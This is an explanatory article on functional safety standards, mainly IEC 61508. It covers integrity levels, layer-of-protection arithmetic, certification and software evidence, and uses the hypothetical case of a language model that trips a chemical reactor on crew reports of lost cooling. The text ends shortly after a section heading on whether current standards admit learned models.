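# Could a Language Model Be Assigned a Certified Safety Function?

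## What is a safety function, and how is its integrity level set?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that stays safe only if something acts when needed, such as a valve closing, a brake engaging or a controller cutting the power. Its central document is IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. Committees have adapted it for particular fields, including process plants (IEC 61511), machinery (IEC 62061) and road vehicles (ISO 26262). The current edition dates from 2010. The next is due in early 2027, according to the *Standards Development* page of the 61508 Association, a British membership body whose members help revise the standard.

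Under all these standards, engineers work out how much they must reduce a risk, divide that reduction among separate protective measures, and require stronger evidence for the measures they rely on more. IEC 61508 grades this reliance by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 (the lowest) to SIL 4 (the highest).

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next fragment of a text is and writes by choosing one fragment after another. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical parameters rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A training procedure adjusts these parameters to fit an enormous body of text. Further training makes the model follow instructions, so the same program can summarise a report, sort messages by topic or send a command to other software.

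Whether a language model could provide a certified part of the risk reduction for a chemical plant, a robot or a car depends first on what a safety function is. Engineers use the term much more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

### From hazard to safe state

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unaltered national edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reprints the main definitions from IEC 61508. Harm is physical injury, or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. IEC 61508 calls the machinery or plant that presents the hazard the "equipment under control".

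For example, a chemical reaction in a steel vessel may give off heat that cooling water carries away. The vessel is the equipment under control, and its hot, pressurised contents are the hazard. If the cooling stops, the reaction heats itself, the pressure climbs and the vessel may rupture. The rupture is the hazardous event, and the harm is what it does to people nearby.

A safety function is meant to "achieve or maintain a safe state" for the equipment with respect to one specific hazardous event. A safe state is a condition in which that event cannot occur. For this vessel, that means the feed is shut and the pressure is let down. An ordinary pressure trip does this with three parts. A sensor measures the pressure, a small dedicated computer (the logic solver) compares the reading with a fixed limit, and valves shut the feed and open a vent once the reading passes the limit.

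Each safety function addresses a specific hazardous event. If the same vessel could also overflow, the trip on high liquid level would be another safety function with its own requirements, even if it shared a valve with the pressure trip. Nobody can certify a device as safe in general, because the definition requires a named event and a named state that prevents it.

IEC 61508 recognises an order of preference in which designers first make the equipment inherently safer, then add guards and protective devices, and then inform the users. Functional safety belongs to the middle step. A designer who can run the reaction in a smaller vessel, or at a concentration too low to run away, should do that before considering trips. Analysts should then assess the remaining risk of the equipment itself without counting any countermeasure, as Johnson points out in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, a set of university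 slides.

The target is tolerable risk. Johnson's slides give the older wording, which defines it as the risk people accept in a given context based on the current values of society. The technical report refers instead to the current state of the art. The two definitions can differ, but under either one, the target is set by a company or a regulator, not by the engineering analysis. They decide how often a rupture may happen, and every integrity level set afterwards depends on that decision.

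IEC 61508 requires any system assigned a safety function to carry out that function and to do so with the necessary integrity, meaning dependably enough. A pressure trip that works in every demonstration meets the first requirement but may still be far too unreliable to meet the second.

### Layers of protection: the reactor example

Plants seldom depend on a single safeguard. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC/ISA 61511-1* (2017) shows the usual order in which safeguards act as a pressure or temperature rises. The ordinary control system keeps the value in its normal range. If the value rises above that range, an alarm prompts an operator to act. At a higher value, an automatic trip shuts the process down. The last safeguard is a mechanical device, such as a relief valve, which opens under pressure alone.

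Process engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to divide the risk reduction among such layers. The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often the initiating event happens, and multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD). A demand is an occasion on which a layer has to act, and the PFD is the average probability that the layer fails to do so. A layer's credit is the risk reduction that the analysis counts it as providing. Two of the method's originators co-wrote *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), which reports that some companies adopted LOPA in the 1990s as a defence against draft rules that would have imposed a minimum SIL for a given consequence, with little regard to the protection already in place.

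An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the vessel's cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. A relief valve fails on 0.01 of demands. The company tolerates a rupture frequency of 0.000005 a year, or one in 200,000 years. Without a trip, the vessel would rupture

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year,

which is 200 times too often. The trip has to close the gap, so it may fail on at most

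0.000005 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.005 of demands.

The inverse, 1 / 0.005 = 200, is the risk reduction factor. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* gives the general formula, in which the required PFD is the hazard rate that the function may let through divided by the demand rate. In the reactor, the trip faces 0.1 demands a year. Since the relief valve catches 99 in every 100 of the trip's failures, the trip may let through 0.0005 a year, and 0.0005 / 0.1 again gives 0.005, which falls in SIL 2.

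The division is easy, and most of the difficulty lies in the numbers that go into it. Bridges and his co-authors report that several companies found relief valves failing on 0.001 to 0.02 of demands, while the isolation valve before or after them had a probability of about 0.01 to 0.04 of being wrongly closed, despite a tag marking it as sealed open. The committee behind the industry's guidelines therefore set the PFD of a relief valve with ordinary isolation valves at 0.1, until the site proves a lower error rate by independent audit or fits something more reliable. If the relief valve's PFD is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the reactor's trip can be allowed to fail on only 0.0005 of demands. The required risk reduction factor rises to 2,000, and the unchanged trip must now meet SIL 3.

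The multiplication is also valid only if the layers are independent. If a power cut stops the cooling pump and also disables the trip's sensor, the trip will fail just when it is needed, and the calculation will not account for this. Bridges and colleagues treat independence as a fundamental rule. Where layers depend on each other, they say, LOPA does not apply, and the analyst has to model the shared causes with event trees or fault trees. They describe companies that modelled one trip with two sensors and two valves as two separate trips. This lowered the calculated PFD, but both "trips" ran through the same logic solver, and a fault there would have disabled them together.

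The reactor example is also simplified in that it has only one initiating event. Chambers compares analyses that treat one cause at a time with analyses that add up all the causes of the same accident. If an overcharge of reactant also threatened the vessel 0.1 times a year, and the same relief valve and trip protected against it, adding the two causes would double the demand rate and halve the permitted PFD to 0.0025. That is still within SIL 2, but closer to SIL 3.

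The required SIL also depends on the tolerable frequency. If a company accepted 0.00005 ruptures a year, the safety function would need a PFD of only 0.05, and SIL 1 would be enough.

### The four levels, and the two ways of measuring them

IEC 61508 assigns each SIL a numerical band. In the table, the bands for PFD and risk reduction come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), and the hourly rates come from the instrument maker PR electronics.

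| Level | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH, per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

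PFD applies where demands are rare. Pepperl+Fuchs, another instrument maker, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. The reactor trip, with one demand in ten years, is well below it. Above that line, the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). An interlock that stops a robot whenever somebody opens the gate may face dozens of demands in a shift. If it fails, the next person through the gate is at risk within minutes, so the relevant measure is how often it fails. The same holds for a function that must work continuously, such as keeping a machine's speed below a limit.

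The bands in the two columns roughly match at one demand a year, where the two modes meet. A year has 8,760 hours, so a PFH of 10⁻⁶ means about 0.009 dangerous failures a year. A function with a PFD of 0.01 that faces one demand a year lets through 0.01 hazardous events a year, which is nearly the same.

A trip that waits for years can break without anybody noticing, so plants test it at intervals. The probability of a hidden fault is close to zero just after a test and grows until the next one, which is why PFD is defined as an average. For a single channel of equipment, the average is roughly λT/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that only a test would reveal and T is the time between tests. With one such failure per million hours and a test every year, the average PFD is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044, which is within the reactor's limit of 0.005. With a test every two years,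 it would be 0.0088, and the trip would still be in the SIL 2 band but would not deliver the risk reduction that the analysis assumed.

The second digit of each of these figures is not very reliable. LOPA is meant to be accurate to an order of magnitude, which suits integrity level bands that are each a factor of ten wide.

More seriously, the formula covers only random hardware failures, which come from wear or chance and have a rate that engineers can estimate. It omits systematic failures, which come from errors in specification, design or manufacture and recur whenever their triggering conditions do. For example, a wrong pressure limit in the software makes the trip fail on every demand, even if the hardware is new. IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures through requirements on how developers work, which become stricter at higher SILs. Software doesn't wear out, whether it is learned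 or written by hand, so the standard relies almost entirely on these requirements for software.

The scale also has a lower limit, SIL 1. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft scope of Part 1 of the third edition, does not cover a system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own and whose required integrity is below SIL 1.

### How cars, machines and aircraft grade the same need

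Other industries also grade how much they depend on a function, but they start from different questions.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 uses the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A up to D, with the label QM (quality management) for hazards that need no special safety measures. Analysts rate each hazardous situation by severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in that situation) and controllability (the chance that the driver or someone else can still avoid the harm). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* lists classes S0 to S3 for severity, E0 to E4 for exposure, and four grades of controllability. A table assigns each combination an ASIL or QM.

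A study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, based on the standard's 2011 edition, shows how much the exposure and controllability ratings can lower a hazard's grade. In one scenario, a driver leaves the highway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control engaged. The radar cannot detect the vehicle ahead around the curve, so the car does not slow enough and may hit it. The severity is S3, the highest rating. But the standard's own examples put exposure at E2 and suggest that a driver can easily cope with the loss of an assistance system, which together give a grade of QM. The study questions whether there is evidence for such a favourable view of drivers. It adds that the hazard's final grade must follow the worst driving situation, and so could well be higher than QM, and that where good statistics are missing, it is cautious to grade by severity alone.

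Machinery designers often use ISO 13849-1, whose performance levels run from a (lowest) to e (highest). According to *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, the designer sets the required level by asking whether the injury would be slight and reversible or severe, whether a person is exposed seldom or often, and whether the person can avoid the harm. "Seldom" means no more than a twentieth of the operating time and no more than once in 15 minutes. The draft edition of the standard that ZVEI used adds a scoring scheme for avoidance, which covers factors such as the speed of the moving part and the user's training.

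Each performance level has a range of failure rates, so the levels can be compared with SILs. Level a runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, which is worse than SIL 1 allows. Levels b and c together cover the SIL 1 range, with the boundary between them at 3 × 10⁻⁶. Level d matches SIL 2, and level e covers all rates below 10⁻⁷. To reach a level, a system must also meet ISO 13849's conditions on circuit structure, fault detection and resistance to common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate channels. The standard does not cover functions that are rarely demanded, so none of its levels applies to the reactor trip.

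Even within machinery, the choice of method can matter. The Finnish research centre VTT had analysts use the methods of ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 to rate nine cases for mobile machines and nine for a robot cell. After 299 risk estimations, VTT's *From risks to requirements* concluded that it was debatable whether the methods gave the right results, and that an industry would at least have to calibrate them to its own level of risk.

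Aircraft certification starts from how a failure would affect the aeroplane. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sorts failure conditions into five classes, "no safety effect", minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and limits the average probability per flight hour for each class. The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁵ for a major condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. No single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is.

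In aviation, software gets a design assurance level ranging from E, for software with no effect on safety, to A, for software whose error could contribute to a catastrophe. The level determines how rigorously developers must work and check their work. It does not represent a failure rate. DO-178C, the industry's guidance for airborne software, states that one cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error as one can for random hardware failures. NHTSA's study found that DO-178C grades software by severity alone.

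The scales measure different things, even where their figures match. SIL 4 and the aircraft requirement for catastrophic conditions both reach down to 10⁻⁹ an hour, but the SIL figure applies to one safety function, while the aviation figure applies to an event that may need failures in several systems. An ASIL gives credit for an alert driver, whom a SIL calculation would have to count separately, if at all. Engineers often treat ASIL D as roughly equivalent to SIL 3. That may help in choosing parts, but evidence gathered for one standard does not establish compliance with another.

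### Who certifies, and what a certificate covers

The IEC writes the standard but does not certify compliance with it. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition's part on definitions, leaves conformity assessment to independent certification bodies. *Certification*, a page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), lists TÜV Rheinland, exida and UL among these bodies and notes that a manufacturer may also certify its own product.

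IEC 61508 requires an independent assessment of functional safety and a safety manual for any component that a maker claims is compliant, but it does not require a certificate. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) warns that anybody may issue a certificate, in any form. Some certification bodies are accredited, which means that a national body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service checks their competence and impartiality, but accreditation is also voluntary. A certificate is therefore only as good as the assessment behind it, and a careful buyer checks its scope before relying on its headline claim.

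A good certificate lists the product's name, its hardware and software versions, the parts of the standard the assessors applied, the safety functions they examined, and the highest SIL the product can support. It also states the limits of use and refers to the safety manual. The association insists that the scope be complete. For example, if a level sensor depends on software and the assessors left the software out or found fault with it, the certification body should not issue a certificate, even if the electronics are good.

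A SIL applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve, so even a sound certificate does not give the component a SIL of its own. According to BSI's draft scope, the standard can apply to part of a safety function but provides no final SIL statement for that part. A component can instead have a systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 for the confidence that its built-in faults are few enough for the matching SIL.

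The reason is that the manufacturer has data on how the component fails, while the plant's designer has the information about the other components, the hazard, the surroundings and the maintenance. Nobody can tell which failures are dangerous without the designer's information. For example, a valve that sticks shut on the reactor's feed line has failed safely, but the same failure on the vent line leaves the vessel under pressure. The 61508 Association adds that for configurable products, some combinations of modules, or some software, may support no SIL at all, even though the product line has a certificate. The safety manual therefore states the use for which the claims hold, and the certificate does not support them outside that use. Intertek (2026), a certifier, tells customers that a certificate "does not automatically mean a product is suitable for your safety function".

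### A trip that reads messages

Suppose now that the reactor's owner proposes a different trip. People on site often learn of lost cooling before it affects the pressure reading. For example, a technician writes to the control room that the pump has stopped, or someone notes in the shift log that the return line has gone cold. The owner connects a language model to the crew's messages and the log. When the crew reports lost cooling, the model sends the trip command, which shuts the feed and depressurises the vessel.

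The proposal has some appeal because people can report the cause of a runaway reaction before a pressure sensor detects its effect, and minutes matter in such a reaction. People also describe the same fault in many ways, with slang, misspellings and half sentences, and a language model would often catch reports that a search for fixed keywords would miss.

Tripping the reactor when the crew reports lost cooling is a safety function under IEC 61508, because it has a specific hazardous event, the rupture, and a definite safe state. If it replaces the pressure trip, it must meet the same requirement, which is SIL 2 with failure on at most 0.005 of demands. A dangerous failure occurs when the crew has reported lost cooling and the model sends the trip command too late or not at all. If the model trips the reactor over a message about last month's drill, the failure is not dangerous, because the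 plant loses production but the vessel does not rupture.

The limit of 0.005 applies to the entire chain. Somebody must notice the lost cooling and write about it, the network must deliver the text, the model must interpret it, and the relays and valves must move. Bridges and colleagues argue that the boundary of a protective layer must include everything that can make it fail, including human error, and they criticise calculations that cover only the instruments. If the crew failed to write in time on 2 per cent of occasions, the function would fail at least four times as often as the limit allows, even with a flawless model. The analysis may also count on the crew to answer the alarm, and LOPA does not let analysts count the same work group twice in one scenario.

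If we generously assume that a truthful message always arrives in time, we can set the crew's part aside. The model, relays and valves together may then fail on at most one report in 200, or 0.005. With hardware like the single-channel example above, tested once a year, the model's share would be only about 0.0006, or roughly one miss in 1,700 reports.

A certificate for the model would have to be as specific as one for a valve. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know this reactor, how its crew writes, or how many minutes pass between loss of cooling and rupture. The certificate could state that one fixed version of the model recognises reports of lost cooling, within a stated time, in messages of a stated kind and language. A safety manual would give the conditions and the evidence for that claim.

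## What evidence does each integrity level require?

A safety function must pass three checks before anyone can claim a SIL for it. Its calculated PFD or PFH must fall within the level's band, its hardware must tolerate enough faults, and its elements must have the right systematic capability. The function's SIL is the lowest of the three results. The first two checks concern random hardware failures, so the case for software depends on systematic capability.

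### Random hardware failures

Engineers sort a device's failures by their effect. A safe failure causes a needless trip, while a dangerous failure would keep the device from acting on a demand. The device's own diagnostics, such as a memory check, reveal some dangerous failures at once. The rest stay hidden until the next periodic test. With λS for the rate of safe failures, λDD for dangerous detected failures and λDU for dangerous undetected failures, two ratios describe the device:

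diagnostic coverage = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

safe failure fraction = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU).

Suppose the reactor's pressure sensor has a built-in processor and averages two failures per million hours: 0.8 safe, 0.9 dangerous but detected, and 0.3 dangerous and undetected. Its diagnostic coverage is 0.9 / 1.2, or 75 per cent, and its safe failure fraction is 1.7 / 2.0, or 85 per cent. With a yearly test, its average PFD is about 0.0013, roughly a quarter of the limit for the whole trip, so the calculation alone would allow a single sensor.

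IEC 61508 nevertheless caps the SIL that such a sensor can support. The cap depends on the safe failure fraction, on the type of device and on the hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous faults that a group of devices can have and still work. A single sensor tolerates none. Two sensors, either of which can trip the reactor, tolerate one. Type A devices are simple, with well-known failure modes and good failure data, and all other devices are type B. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a chapter of NTNU course material, gives the limits:

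| Safe failure fraction | Type A, tolerating 0 / 1 / 2 faults | Type B, tolerating 0 / 1 / 2 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 | not allowed / SIL 1 / 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 |

A sensor with a processor is usually type B. With a safe failure fraction of 85 per cent, a single type B sensor supports only SIL 1, so the reactor's SIL 2 trip needs two. If the manufacturer improved the diagnostics so that they missed only 0.15 dangerous failures per million hours, the safe failure fraction would rise to 92.5 per cent and one sensor would be enough. A computer running a language model would also be type B, because nobody can list with certainty all the ways a complex processor may fail.

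Lundteigen compares these caps to brake pads on the PFD calculation. An engineer who uses optimistic failure rates will calculate a PFD that is too low and may then design a trip that is too simple. The safe failure fraction is an imperfect safeguard, though. If the sensor above had 2.8 safe failures per million hours instead of 0.8, its fraction would also be 92.5 per cent, but it would be just as dangerous and would trip the plant more often. The standard limits this effect by excluding failures of parts that play no role in the function.

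A manufacturer with extensive field data can use a different rule, route 2H, which ignores the safe failure fraction and the device type. It requires no redundancy for a rarely demanded SIL 2 function, tolerance of one fault for SIL 3, and tolerance of two for SIL 4. But the PFD calculation must include the uncertainty in the failure rates, for example by showing with 90 per cent confidence that the PFD is below the limit. Lundteigen reports that the certifier exida suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which 1,000 devices would accumulate in 3.4 years. Upgrading the device's hardware or software can invalidate those data.

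Redundancy also has a limit that these figures don't account for. Two identical sensors protect the reactor if a component breaks in one of them, but both run the same program, so if it misreads a certain range of pressures, both sensors will too.

### Why software gets no failure probability

A program's failure rate depends on how many faults remain in it and how often the plant produces the inputs that trigger them, and the developers know neither number. Ladkin argues in *The Use of Formal Methods* that software engineering has no practical statistical way to assess software risk at anything like the level acceptably safe operation would need. He says this is partly why the standard mostly regulates the development process.

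The process is supposed to give the finished program certain properties. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists 16 of them, including completeness, correctness, predictability, simplicity, and the ability to be safely modified. Developers follow more than 200 requirements in the standard that contribute to these properties, rather than building in each one separately. Meeting the requirements should produce evidence that the software has the properties.

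This inference is the weakest part of the scheme. Ladkin points out that nobody has reliably demonstrated a causal connection between development methods and product quality, which also depends on how well people applied the methods. Software can therefore have a systematic capability of 2 without anyone having measured that it fails on fewer than one demand in a hundred.

### The software lifecycle, step by step

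IEC 61508 divides software development into phases and requires a documented check at the end of each. The 61508 Association's guide *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) and accompanying checklist (2023), both from a British assessment scheme, show what an assessor looks for.

**Safety requirements.** The developers first write down what the software must do, starting from the requirements for the whole safety function. Lundteigen gives three examples that suit the reactor: the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure, it shall do so within 500 milliseconds, and an invalid pressure signal shall lead to a predefined safe state. Each requirement needs its own identifier, a link to the system requirement behind it, and wording precise enough to test. Together they must cover every mode of operation, including start-up, maintenance and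 foreseeable abnormal conditions.

Rules are hard to word precisely. Ladkin gives the example of a rule that the door shall not be shut after the horse has bolted. He asks which door the rule means if there are two, and whether the horse has bolted once it starts to run or only when it is out of sight. Similarly, somebody would have to decide whether a message that the return line "feels a bit cool" counts as "The crew reports lost cooling."

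*Safety-critical software in machinery applications* (Malm, Vuori and colleagues, 2011) reports statistics showing that most software defects arise while developers specify requirements and design the architecture. Faults in the specification are usually missing requirements, which tests seldom reveal because testers compare the program with the same incomplete specification. Assessors following the checklist therefore look closely at any requirement that developers have rewritten many times.

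**Architecture.** Next, the developers divide the software into parts and decide how the parts communicate. In the pressure trip, an input module reads the pressure, a logic module compares it with the limit, and an output module commands the valves. The design must state how the software detects and responds to faults. If the same computer also runs other programs, such as a trend display, the developers must treat all the software on it as safety software unless they can show that the other programs cannot disturb the trip by taking its memory or processor time. Keeping the safety software small and separate is therefore worthwhile. Malm and colleagues add that larger programs have more defects relative to their size.

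**Detailed design and code.** The developers then specify each module and the tests it must pass. They should keep modules small and simple, with few connections between them. They write the code in a strongly typed programming language so that the compiler can catch many mistakes in how the program uses its data. They also avoid features that are hard to check, such as recursion. Other people review the code against the design. This review can range from a check by one colleague to a formal inspection in which the programmer may do no more than give an introductory briefing.

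**Module tests and integration.** The developers test each module on its own and record how much of its code the tests exercised. If they miss the required coverage, they must record a justifiable reason. They then combine the modules, and later the software and hardware, and test each combination against expected results they wrote down during the design. The records identify the testers, the test environment and the exact versions of the software and hardware.

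**Validation.** The developers test the completed software against the safety requirements, following a plan they wrote before designing it. The plan defines the input signals, expected outputs and pass criteria. For the reactor, it would include rising pressure, a failed sensor, a loss of power and foreseeable operator mistakes. The tests also check that the software does nothing unintended.

**Modification.** A later change starts with an authorised request that names the hazards it may affect. Suppose the plant's operators want to lower the pressure limit during start-up. An impact analysis identifies the affected modules and documents, and the developers return to the earliest phase that the change affects and repeat the checks from there. They must also be able to rebuild any earlier version exactly, so they keep the source code, test results and development tools under version control.

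### How the techniques change from SIL 1 to SIL 4

These phases apply at every SIL. The techniques within them become stricter as the level rises, and tables in the standard grade each technique by level. HR means highly recommended, R means recommended, and a dash means no recommendation either way. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to explain why. The following rows come from Parasoft's *Guide to Achieving Functional Safety in Industrial Automation*, by a maker of testing tools:

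| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests execute every statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests take every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | R | R | R | HR |
| Formal inspection | R | R | HR | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |

Suppose one line of the reactor's software trips the reactor if the pressure is high or the sensor signal is invalid. Statement coverage needs only one test, with high pressure and a valid signal, because that test executes every statement, including the trip command. Branch coverage also needs a test in which the reactor does not trip, so the testers add one with normal pressure and a valid signal. Neither test checks whether the software handles an invalid signal correctly. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own, so it needs a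 third test, with normal pressure and an invalid signal.

The standard is also stricter at higher levels about how developers write requirements. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, carefully structured language may be acceptable. At SIL 3, the standard highly recommends semi-formal methods, such as state diagrams with a defined meaning. At SIL 4, it highly recommends formal methods, in which developers write the requirements in mathematical logic and can prove things about them.

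Formal methods are not compulsory, even at SIL 4. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) reports that major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make them mandatory at that level. A British defence procurement standard once required developers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally, but its third issue recommended civil standards such as IEC 61508. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) observes that some organisations lack the resources for formal methods, although, according to the standards, finding discrepancies early saves considerable money later.

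Ladkin also objects to the term "formal methods" because it covers too many activities to be useful as a requirement. A summer intern who proves something about a design has used formal methods, but she may have misunderstood the requirements. Even an expert's proof that the design meets the requirements does not show that the code follows the design. Ladkin wants developers to show separately that the design meets the requirements, that the source code follows the design, and that the instructions the processor executes match the source code.

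An annex to the standard partly answers this concern by grading how rigorously developers apply a technique. Level R1 has few or no objective criteria for success, as when testers use their own judgement to choose cases. Level R2 has objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a coverage target. Level R3 requires systematic reasoning that the property holds, such as a proof. The annex proposes R1 for SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available rigour for SIL 4. Although this is only guidance, it shows that the reactor's SIL 2 software can rely much more on ordinary testing and judgement than SIL 4 software. The reactor's software still needs explicit requirements, a reviewed design and a record of every change.

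### Three routes to systematic capability

Few developers write all their software from scratch, so the standard provides three routes for justifying an existing element. Route 1S applies when the original developers followed the standard at the appropriate level. Route 2S, or proven in use, relies on the element's operating history. Route 3S is an assessment of an element whose developers did not follow the standard. An owner who bought a general-purpose language model for the message-reading trip would have to justify it by one of these routes.

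Popularity alone does not make a product proven in use. The supplier needs auditable records of how many copies are running, a database of reported faults, and evidence that the earlier use resembles the new one. If the operating hours come from several versions, the supplier must justify with numbers why those versions can be treated as one. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives a requirement of 30 million failure-free hours, at 95 per cent confidence, for a SIL 2 function in high or continuous demand.

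Such a history is weaker evidence for software than for a valve. Analog Devices notes that software failures depend on which inputs the program receives, not on how long it has run. A thousand copies that process the same easy inputs provide little evidence about an input that none of them has processed. Users may also restart a program after a glitch and never report it, and a backup system may hide a failure. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* explains that a proven-in-use argument does not replace the limits on hardware architecture, the calculation of random failures or the rules for what the system does when it detects a fault.

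Route 3S suits an element with too little operating history. The buyer must write requirements for the new application, as precisely as for any other safety software, and obtain a design specification detailed enough to compare with them. The evidence must include documented reviews and tests of all the code. It must also identify every credible way the element can fail and show that functions the buyer does not need cannot interfere. In effect, the buyer reconstructs much of the evidence a compliant developer would have produced, which is difficult without the original developer's help.

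The routes can be used in sequence. For example, operating history could support an old release, an assessment could cover the changes made since, and compliant development could cover all later changes. An element whose systematic capability is too low on its own can also be used with others if the combination reaches the level the safety function needs.

### The safety manual and the assessor

Whichever route the supplier takes, the buyer needs a safety manual to use the element correctly. The manual lists the element's exact version, the hardware and software it needs, its known faults, and the assumptions behind the safety claims. It also defines the element's safe state and its response to faults. It must state what competence the buyer needs, which risks remain for the buyer to control, and how the supplier has dealt with security, or that the supplier has not considered it. Every claim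 needs evidence, and the 61508 Association's guide rules out any element that has no evidence to support its assessment.

An assessor then judges whether all this evidence is adequate. At SIL 1, an independent person is enough, meaning someone who did not do the work and is not responsible for it. At SIL 2, the assessor may be an independent person or belong to an independent department. At SIL 3, the assessor must belong to an independent department or an independent organisation, and at SIL 4, to an independent organisation. An independent organisation can be another part of the same company if it has separate management and resources.

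Where the standard leaves a choice, complexity, new technology and a lack of experience with similar designs are all reasons to choose the more independent assessor. A trip that used a language model would raise all three concerns, so an independent department would be the natural minimum even at SIL 2.

An independent assessment may examine only a sample of the developers' evidence. In the process-plant assessments Lundteigen describes, one or two people typically prepare for a few days, spend one or two days on site, and examine selected documents in depth. They do not produce evidence of their own.

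### Evidence for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 grades software techniques for road vehicles in much the same way, with "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended and "o" for no recommendation. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces its table of error-handling mechanisms. At ASIL C, the only mechanism rated "++" is graceful degradation, in which the software gives up less important functions to protect safety. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also rated "++". This can mean two differently written programs doing the same job.

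DO-178C sets objectives for aircraft software that depend on the software's design assurance level. Under the standard, testers derive tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

| ISO 26262 | Coverage it highly recommends | DO-178C | Coverage it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
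| ASIL A | statements | Level D | requirements only, no measure of the code |
| ASIL B | statements and branches | Level C | statements |
| ASIL C | branches | Level B | statements and decisions |
| ASIL D | branches and MC/DC | Level A | statements, decisions and MC/DC |

The rows follow the order of the grades and do not imply that the grades are equivalent. Decision coverage requires each decision in the code to evaluate to both true and false during testing, which is close to branch coverage. All three standards call for MC/DC most strongly at the highest grade, but DO-178C makes it an objective, while IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 let a developer argue for an alternative. ISO 26262 requires less operating history than IEC 61508 because it accepts 70 per cent confidence, so a failure rate that takes 30 million hours to show under IEC 61508 takes only 12 million under ISO 26262.

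### What edition 3 changes

Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. According to the IEC's summary of changes (2026), the software part keeps the lifecycle and the graded techniques but revises several requirements. Rules for reusing existing software, which the IEC published separately in 2016, move into the standard and now extend to systematic capability 3 and 4. The new edition also clarifies the use of formal methods in every phase and refers to a 2024 specification on mathematical and logical techniques for establishing exact properties of software. This brings the standard closer to the precision that Ladkin wanted.

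During architectural design, while the software's structure is still easy to change, developers will have to analyse how the software could fail. Edition 2 placed this analysis in the functional safety assessment. Developers will also have to meet new requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken) and more explicit rules for development tools.

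For hardware, the IEC lists new requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), by an engineer at a consultancy, predicts that the rules on diagnostics will settle a frequent dispute with assessors about whether a diagnostic function needs its own diagnostics. The IEC says the general part adds more detailed requirements on staff competence and on the independence of those who check their work.

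Edition 3 also begins to address how machine builders can use complex equipment that suppliers developed under ISO 26262. Gofore gives the example of three-dimensional laser scanners, which mobile machines need but few of which comply with IEC 61508.

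## Do current standards and laws admit learned models?

The tables of techniques in the current software part of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) have one row on artificial intelligence (AI), titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and grades it NR, for "not recommended", at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. A developer can still use an NR technique, but has to give reasons during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement.

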